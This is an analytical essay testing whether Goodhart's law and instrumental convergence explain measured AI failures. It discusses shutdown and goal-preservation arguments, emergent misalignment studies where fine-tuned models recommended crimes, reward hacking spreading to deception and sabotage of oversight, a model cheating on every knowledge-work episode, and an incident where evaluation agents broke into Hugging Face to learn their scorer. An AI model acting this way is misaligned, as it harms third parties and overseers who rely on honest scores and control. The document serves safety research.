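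In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic imagines that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic thinks that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up something she needs to get one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answer that by the time the wall is left unpainted, painting it is no longer Marian's goal, so she never fails at anything she is still trying to do.

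The disagreement depends on how an agent judges the future. Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips a day for five days, but can choose to want cakes instead from tomorrow. If it judges all five days by its present goal, keeping that goal gives 50 paperclips and switching gives 10. If it considers only today, both options give 10 paperclips, so it has no reason to resist the switch. A machine that judged each day by the goal it had on that day might prefer to switch to a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

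Marian's critic seems right about the first kind of machine, which is the kind most arguments about AI risk concern. Gallow's model gives the same result. Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes, and changing her desires would make her pick the second. If she keeps her desires, she can get whichever prize she now prefers. If she may also care about whether her desires change, and all the possibilities are equally promising in advance, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

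Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful and says that the argument isn't a prediction. The paper therefore argues that rationality doesn't *require* agents to preserve their goals, but it doesn't show that they won't.

### How an AI chooses

A list of possible plans isn't enough to establish convergence. Even if most plans for reaching most goals involve staying on, whether a system stays on depends on how it picks a plan. A system that imitates a person who always agrees to stop working when asked might never compare the value of stopping with the value of continuing. The same plans would be available to it, but most of them wouldn't affect what it did.

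The commenter on Gallow's draft thought that convergence would appear "regardless of the exact decision theory used by the agent." This is right for some differences between decision theories. Gallow distinguishes agents that choose a whole plan and stick to it from agents that reconsider at each step, and in the small example both avoid shutdown three times in four. But the imitator doesn't choose between outcomes by any decision theory.

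A critic of the timing problem objected on more practical grounds that developers will probably build systems that judge the future by the values they have at the time, because people roughly do this, current AI seems to do it somewhat, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it rests on facts about people and current AI, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a claim about any likely superintelligence, however alien. The narrower claim seems acceptable, since the systems that matter are the ones people will build.

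### What the thesis excludes

The general instrumental convergence thesis excludes almost nothing. It is the claim that "several" values are useful for a "wide range" of goals and that "many" agents will probably pursue them, so an agent that lets people switch it off can always be counted as an exception. Gallow proves that if an agent may care about anything, including its own acts, every available act is the best one for infinitely many possible desires. If the agent's desires are random and it has three acts to choose from, each has at least a 25 percent chance of being chosen.

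The formal versions do rule out some outcomes within their models. In the small example, if agents' rewards were independent draws and only a third of a large group avoided shutdown, something would be wrong with the model. But nobody draws AI systems' goals at random from all possible goals, so observing trained systems can't test the figure of 3/4 directly. To make a testable claim, a defender has to specify which goals a training method tends to produce and then calculate the result, as in the table of bonuses. Those goals are the class *K* that the convergence argument pattern left open.

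### One derivation with different additions

Most of the behaviours on the list do share part of a derivation. An agent prefers situations from which it can bring about more of what its present goal might favour. To get from there to each behaviour, we need something further:

| Behaviour | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The agent could get the result of its own shutdown by staying on and doing nothing |
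| Goal preservation | The agent judges its later choices by its present goal |
| Self-improvement | Improvement costs little, and the agent doesn't mind the change itself |
| Resource acquisition | The resource helps with whatever the agent wants and costs little to get |

People can have evidence for any one of these without evidence for the others, so a critic may reject goal preservation and keep the rest. The thesis is still more unified than Goodhart's law, because every derivation depends on the shared part. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions that part. It argues that these arguments need an account of what "promoting" a goal means, and examines whether the existing accounts can support the conclusions about danger.

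The shared part also suggests that giving a system a task it can finish quickly and with few resources, such as fetching one quart of milk, should weaken its reasons for all four behaviours. A ready replacement would weaken its reason to survive, but it might still have reason to acquire more servers while it was running. If systems with such small tasks gathered resources and guarded their goals just as much as systems with vast, open-ended projects, the common derivation would not explain why.

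### From useful to actual takeover

The direction of explanation is sound if an agent really has a goal and plans how to achieve it, because the goal and the available options come first and the pursuit of power follows from them. But this explains only why power would be useful. To explain a takeover, we also need to know why an agent would consider the attempt worthwhile.

Suppose a system values complete control at 1, a failed takeover attempt at 0.1, and continuing under human control at 0.9. An attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 89 percent. If a second system values continuing under human control at 0.2, the threshold is about 11 percent. Both systems would find absolute power useful, but only the second is dangerous when its chances are poor. This difference depends on what each system wants and how well people already provide it, which the convergence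 thesis does not specify. Tarsney says the most interesting calculation would be how often an agent seeks power when success is unlikely and failure would leave it worse off, but leaves this for future research.

A strong aversion to harming people would also change the calculation. Thorstad's bank example shows that an agent can find something useful, know how to get it and still have decisive reasons not to. A defender can reply that people don't yet know how to make sure an AI has such reasons. This is a good reply, but it relies on alignment being difficult, which instrumental convergence doesn't establish.

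### Why a general risk may need a general explanation

When critics ask which goals future systems will have, a defender can answer that the thesis is meant to explain why systems with many different goals might be dangerous. Nobody knows which goals they will have, so an explanation that depended on one goal would cover only a small part of the risk. The thesis therefore leaves out the particular goal, for the same reason that the gas law leaves out the paths of the molecules.

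The precise probability may not matter much for this purpose either. Tarsney remarks that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. A company that can't rule out power-seeking has a reason to test for it before release, even if most systems it tests turn out to be harmless. Gallow and Thorstad mainly conclude that the arguments for catastrophe fall short, which doesn't show that advanced AI will be safe.

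This defence works only if the details it leaves out make little difference. In the small shutdown example they made a large difference, since a modest bonus reduced the figure from 75 to 50 percent. Random goals represent our ignorance, and we have no reason to think training produces goals by anything like a random draw. The defence works better for absolute power, which is attractive to almost any agent that cares about outcomes, but then the risk depends mostly on whether systems will ever have a realistic chance of getting it. Researchers could learn how much the details matter by giving otherwise similar systems very different goals and comparing how often they resist shutdown or take resources they weren't given.

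## Testing the groupings against measured failures

If several AI failures belong together for a deeper reason than a shared name, models that have one should tend to have the others, further training that worsens one should worsen the others, and a remedy for one should help with the rest. The first prediction is the easiest to satisfy by accident, because many things can make models differ in several ways at once. Experiments that deliberately change a model provide better evidence.

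Failures in a group should also predict each other better than they predict failures outside it. Goodhart's law groups reward hacking with flattery, and instrumental convergence groups power-seeking with resistance to shutdown. If a model's tendency to flatter predicts its power-seeking as well as its reward hacking, something may well connect all four failures, but neither principle explains what it is.

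### One factor across 37 behaviours

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine companies on 37 behaviours, such as protecting private data, accepting correction and not agreeing with users just to please them. Their 904 scenarios put the models under pressure to behave badly. In one, a user wants help with a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user replies that Uber lost money for years too, and later claims to have raised $2 million for an earlier company.

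Claude Opus 4.5, also one of the 24 models, scored each conversation from 1 to 5, where 5 meant exemplary behaviour. Average scores ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Petrova and Burden then applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of the 37 scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component captured 60.2 percent of the variation and the second 7.8 percent. If the behaviours were unrelated and there were very many models, each component would capture about 1/37 of the variation, or 2.7 percent. With only 24 models, chance produces some apparent structure, so they also compared these figures with random data, in which the first component stays below about 14 percent in 95 cases out of 100. Only the first component of the real scores exceeded that threshold.

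So models that do well on one behaviour tend to do well on most others. The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54, and Petrova and Burden compare the common factor to general intelligence in people. A framework that predicted this pattern could claim mutual information unification, since each score tells us something about the others. But the pattern doesn't match either framework's grouping:

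| Behaviour | Framework that claims it | Correlation with the common factor |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting flattery | Goodhart's law | 0.89 |
| Not hacking rewards | Goodhart's law | 0.86 |
| Not seeking power | Instrumental convergence | 0.74 |
| Accepting shutdown | Instrumental convergence | −0.11 |

The first three follow the common factor closely, although they come from both frameworks. Accepting shutdown hardly follows it, although self-preservation is the most familiar example of instrumental convergence. The analysis also found no reliable second factor that might separate the two frameworks' behaviours.

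The negative correlation in the shutdown result should mean that better-behaved models supported a kill switch slightly less, because the scoring guide gives a high score to models that support one. Petrova and Burden instead take it to mean that better-behaved models show less self-preservation. A correlation of −0.11 among 24 models could easily be due to chance. The sample question also asks whether the model would like people to remove its kill switch, and the answer may not predict what the model would do about a real one.

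### Why a common factor need not be a common cause

A correlation between failures across models describes how the models differ from one another, so it doesn't show that the failures share a mechanism inside each model. Suppose one company has ten teams, each repairing a different failure, and another company has none. The first company's models will do better on all ten, so the failures will correlate strongly across the two companies' models. But because the repairs are separate, if the first company dissolved the team that works on flattery, flattery might return in its next model while the other nine failures stayed away.

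Differences between companies may explain part of the result. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41, which Petrova and Burden attribute mainly to large companies investing more in safety. Models from the same company also tend to share data and methods, so the 24 models provide fewer than 24 independent cases.

Capability matters as well. For 19 of the models, Petrova and Burden could compare the common factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. The correlation was 0.72, so the two share about 52 percent of their variance (0.72²). This could account for much of the link between two failures. Suppose two behaviours correlate at 0.54 with each other, and each correlates at 0.6 with capability (an invented figure). Among equally capable models, the correlation between them would be only

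(0.54 − 0.6²) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.28.

The pattern could also come from the judge, because one model produced all the scores. To check this, Petrova and Burden had people rate 50 of the conversations, and the average human score correlated with the judge's at 0.84. But people and the judge hardly agreed on which faults a conversation contained, with agreement of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that scored answers mostly on general impression could produce both results, and it would also make separate failures look related. Models from OpenAI and Google ranked the conversations much as Claude did, so bias towards Claude isn't the problem, though all three judges could share blind spots.

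Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the common factor may only reflect developers applying similar training to many problems. The factor is also compatible with large differences within a single model. Phan and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-6 Sol cheated in every knowledge-work episode and on none of the software-engineering tasks. A model's average can be a good guide to its rank even when it is a poor guide to what the model does in a particular task.

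### Training on one bad habit

Experiments that change a model avoid many of these problems. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary language model (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. The model gave misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

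Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly malicious and those trained on correct answers did not, which shows that the effect depended on the content of the training and not only on its narrowness. When a copy trained only on bad advice about car maintenance was asked for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

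The same thing happened when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from another model, o3-mini. A reward is just a number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they suspect the training drew on something the model already contained.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to look for the cause of misalignment in fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o. Out of 2.1 million features, it identified ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most effective one seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned copies less so. After training on insecure code, further training on only 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment completely.

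Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. By adjusting single features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models nearly back to its original level. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

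Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists in a model before any harmful training. He had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers twice, once with a note that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once with a note that the speaker was careful. Because the answers were identical, differences in the model's internal activity had to come from the notes. These differences looked similar in four unrelated subjects, including code and sport. When Nadaf blocked the corresponding part of the activity throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to none. Blocking a random part of the same size made no difference, and adding the reckless pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

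There are two reasons for caution. Blocking this activity also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so the experiment doesn't show that one can stop the habit from spreading without removing the habit itself. Nadaf also couldn't reproduce the striking contrast in the original finding. In his model, insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, while the same code framed as teaching material led to them 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. His measurements of the first training step did show a small difference in the expected direction.

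### Which boundary the spread follows

In these experiments, several failures change together when researchers alter one of them, but the group is hard to derive from either principle.

The five-line Goodhart pattern doesn't fit the model that learned bad advice about cars and then recommended robbing a bank. The pattern requires that training selected the model for a high score and that the bad behaviour is what scored highly. Training rewarded the model for wrong advice about cars or had it copy such advice, but nothing in training favoured bank robbery. In these experiments the designers chose wrong answers on purpose, which weakens the defence that the training data was a proxy for good advice. Instrumental convergence explains the case no better, because it's hard to see which goal the model would advance by getting a user arrested.

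Some misaligned answers look like instrumental convergence, but they could also come from the model imitating a fictional villain. For example, one test prompt asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a model might answer with plans for total control under either explanation. If the model seeks power as a means to its goal, it should stop when power is useless for the task. A model playing a villain should keep talking about power even then, and should also be more sarcastic and manipulative in ways that gain it nothing. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful training strengthened features related to sarcasm as well as deception and manipulation, which fits the villain explanation better.

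The boundary seems to depend on what sort of character would write the training examples. In Nadaf's version of this idea, a model treats its training examples as evidence about their author and revises its picture of that author everywhere. On a rival account, the changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. His experiments somewhat favour the first account, since the structure was already there before the harmful training. Neither account would cover the CoastRunners agent, which was not trained on text.

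One of OpenAI's experiments bears more directly on Goodhart's law. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that models that learned to hack rewards in real coding tasks showed no broad misalignment, but did show more deception and sabotage of oversight. This spread is narrower than the one from bad advice. It also makes more sense for an agent that wants a high score, since hiding a hack and disabling a check both protect the score. But instrumental convergence also covers sabotage of oversight, so the result connects failures from the two frameworks instead of separating them.

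### Ten failures, treated one at a time

The remaining prediction is that related failures respond to a common remedy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes close to testing it. In the study, teams of five AI agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that reduce ten failures, including flattery, deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. Each team worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, and then saw the model's results on three to five tests of that failure.

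For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues held back a further test that the agents never saw. The top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten of these tests. The best methods also worked on larger models.

These results show that training can reduce each failure, but not that one remedy reduces several. Chen and colleagues point out that each run measured only the failure it targeted, so a method could have made another failure worse without affecting its score. The hidden tests don't measure effects on other failures either, because Chen and colleagues chose them to involve the same mechanism as the tests the agents saw. They note that one failure can have several mechanisms. For example, a model may lie under pressure or because a user tells it to, and a remedy for the first may not help with the second.

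Remedies sometimes didn't even carry over between tests of the same failure. In one run, the agents saw results from only one test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is processing. Their best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one on that test. On two other prompt injection tests, it closed 2.0 percent of the gap in one and widened the gap by 11.9 percent in the other.

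The choice of tests gives one small hint of transfer. The hidden test for reward hacking came from *MACHIAVELLI*, a collection of text-based games in which players can gain by behaving unethically, and some of the tests for power-seeking came from the same games. A treatment for reward hacking therefore improved behaviour in a setting that researchers also use to measure power-seeking. This might mean that the two failures have something in common, or only that researchers have not distinguished them clearly.

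In two further experiments, agents did treat ten failures together, in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The list was different and included misinformation, emotional reliance on the model and encouraging self-harm, but not reward hacking or power-seeking. In the larger model, 141 of 227 attempts led to improvement on all ten. But the agents were aiming for this, so an attempt could succeed by combining ten separate remedies.

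In the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt at a common remedy beat the best acceptable one on nine of the ten failures, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. A model that says less has fewer chances to flatter, mislead or help a criminal. This remedy works on many failures because they all involve giving an answer, so its success reveals little about why the answers are bad.

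The missing test would take fairly little work because Chen and colleagues have already treated flattery, prompt injection and reward hacking in the same small model, Qwen3.5-2B. They could run each of the three treated versions on the tests for the other two failures. If Goodhart's law identifies a real group, the treatment for reward hacking should reduce flattery more than it reduces prompt injection, which depends on whose instructions a model follows. To test instrumental convergence, they would need to treat power-seeking and see whether resistance to shutdown falls too. Both frameworks could be used to predict a common remedy for the failures they group together, but nobody has tested that prediction for either.

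### Safety methods that fail together

Another question is whether different safety methods fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider seven safety methods and seven conditions that might cause them to fail. The question matters because developers increasingly rely on several methods at once. If ten methods each fail one time in ten, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together.

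Three of the methods fit easily into current practice: training on human ratings, training on ratings from an AI, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judge that five of the seven conditions could cause all three to fail. In one of the five, checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it, and in another, models pretend to share their developers' goals from early in training.

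The condition about checking answers gives Goodhart's law some support. If an evaluator can't tell good work from bad, every method that trains on its verdicts will reward the same mistakes, and better evaluation should help all of them. Dung and Mai think this condition could also cause debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, to fail, but they don't think it would do the same to methods that adjust a model's internal activity directly. A Goodhart theorist would expect roughly this difference between the methods.

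But these are judgements from reading and argument, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Their text and summary table disagree about one method, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AIs to solve. According to the text, deception and collusion could defeat it, but the table marks it as safe from both. Even if the remedies share a weakness, the failures may have different causes.

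### When failures are mostly random

Both frameworks assume that failures have a direction, towards a higher score in one case and towards power in the other. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error has any consistent direction at all. They give the model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

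Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so all the error is variance. A model that alternates between 12 and 16 has an average squared error of 20, with 16 from bias and 4 from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*, which in these three cases is 0, 100 and 20 percent.

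They adapted this measure to each task. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk. On nearly every task, they sampled at least 30 answers to each question.

Errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because when Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were clearly more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as expected.

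Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This challenges instrumental convergence, because a takeover would require many steps that all serve the same end. If errors scatter more with each step, a long plan is likely to fail. The conclusion matters less for Goodhart's law, because they say their tasks had no serious fault in the stated objective. Where the objective *is* faulty, they expect that the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. They see their results as a reason to do more work on reward hacking.

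The evidence is weaker than it looks, even against instrumental convergence. Bias, or consistent error, doesn't show that a model has a goal, since a model could always misremember the date of a battle without pursuing one. In the software tasks, success meant passing tests, so an agent that passed them all by cheating would have no error to analyse.

The measure also treats rare events as random. Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task. Count a harmful attempt as 1 and a harmless one as 0, with 0 as the right answer. The average squared error is then *p*, of which *p*² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance, so the error-incoherence is

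*p*(1 − *p*) / *p* = 1 − *p*.

A model that tried to escape human control once in a thousand attempts would have an error-incoherence of 99.9 percent, even if it planned that attempt carefully. GPT-6 Sol's cheating in knowledge work, which happened every time, would score zero. The figure therefore depends on how often the model does harm, not on whether it does so on purpose.

A dangerous systematic error can also remain when bias makes up a smaller share of a model's total error. If a better model reduces bias from 80 to 4 and variance from 20 to 6, its incoherence rises from 20 to 60 percent, but it still makes the systematic error. The models in the study also date from 2025, and later systems handle much longer tasks, which requires them to correct some of their own mistakes. Hägele and colleagues expect that kind of correction to reduce incoherence.

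### One intrusion, two classifications

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and judged that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. At least some long failures aren't a hot mess, then, because an intrusion takes many steps that build on one another.

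This case fits both frameworks. On the Goodhart reading, the agents pursued the score, which was a proxy for the skill the evaluation was supposed to measure. On the convergence reading, the agents broke into a company because information and access were useful for their goal, as they would be for many others. METR's finding about motive doesn't decide between the two readings. It suggests what the agents were after, which favours Goodhart's law, but breaking into another company's systems to get it is the kind of means that instrumental convergence describes. Each reading may be right about a different part of the event.

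The readings still imply different precautions, so it would be useful to know which matters more. Researchers could repeat the situation in a sealed simulation and tell the agents exactly how the scorer works. If the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, most of the break-ins should stop. If the break-ins continue wherever access would help with the task, that would support the convergence reading. Researchers could also leave passwords and spare computers within reach that are useless for the score but would help with many other goals. Agents that only pursue scores should ignore them.

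Another test is to compare these agents with copies of the model saved before most of its reinforcement learning. If the strict version of Goodhart's law is right and the agents look for the scorer because training selected them for high scores, the earlier copies should look for it much less often, even when they are capable of doing so. If they look for it just as often, the habit came from somewhere else.
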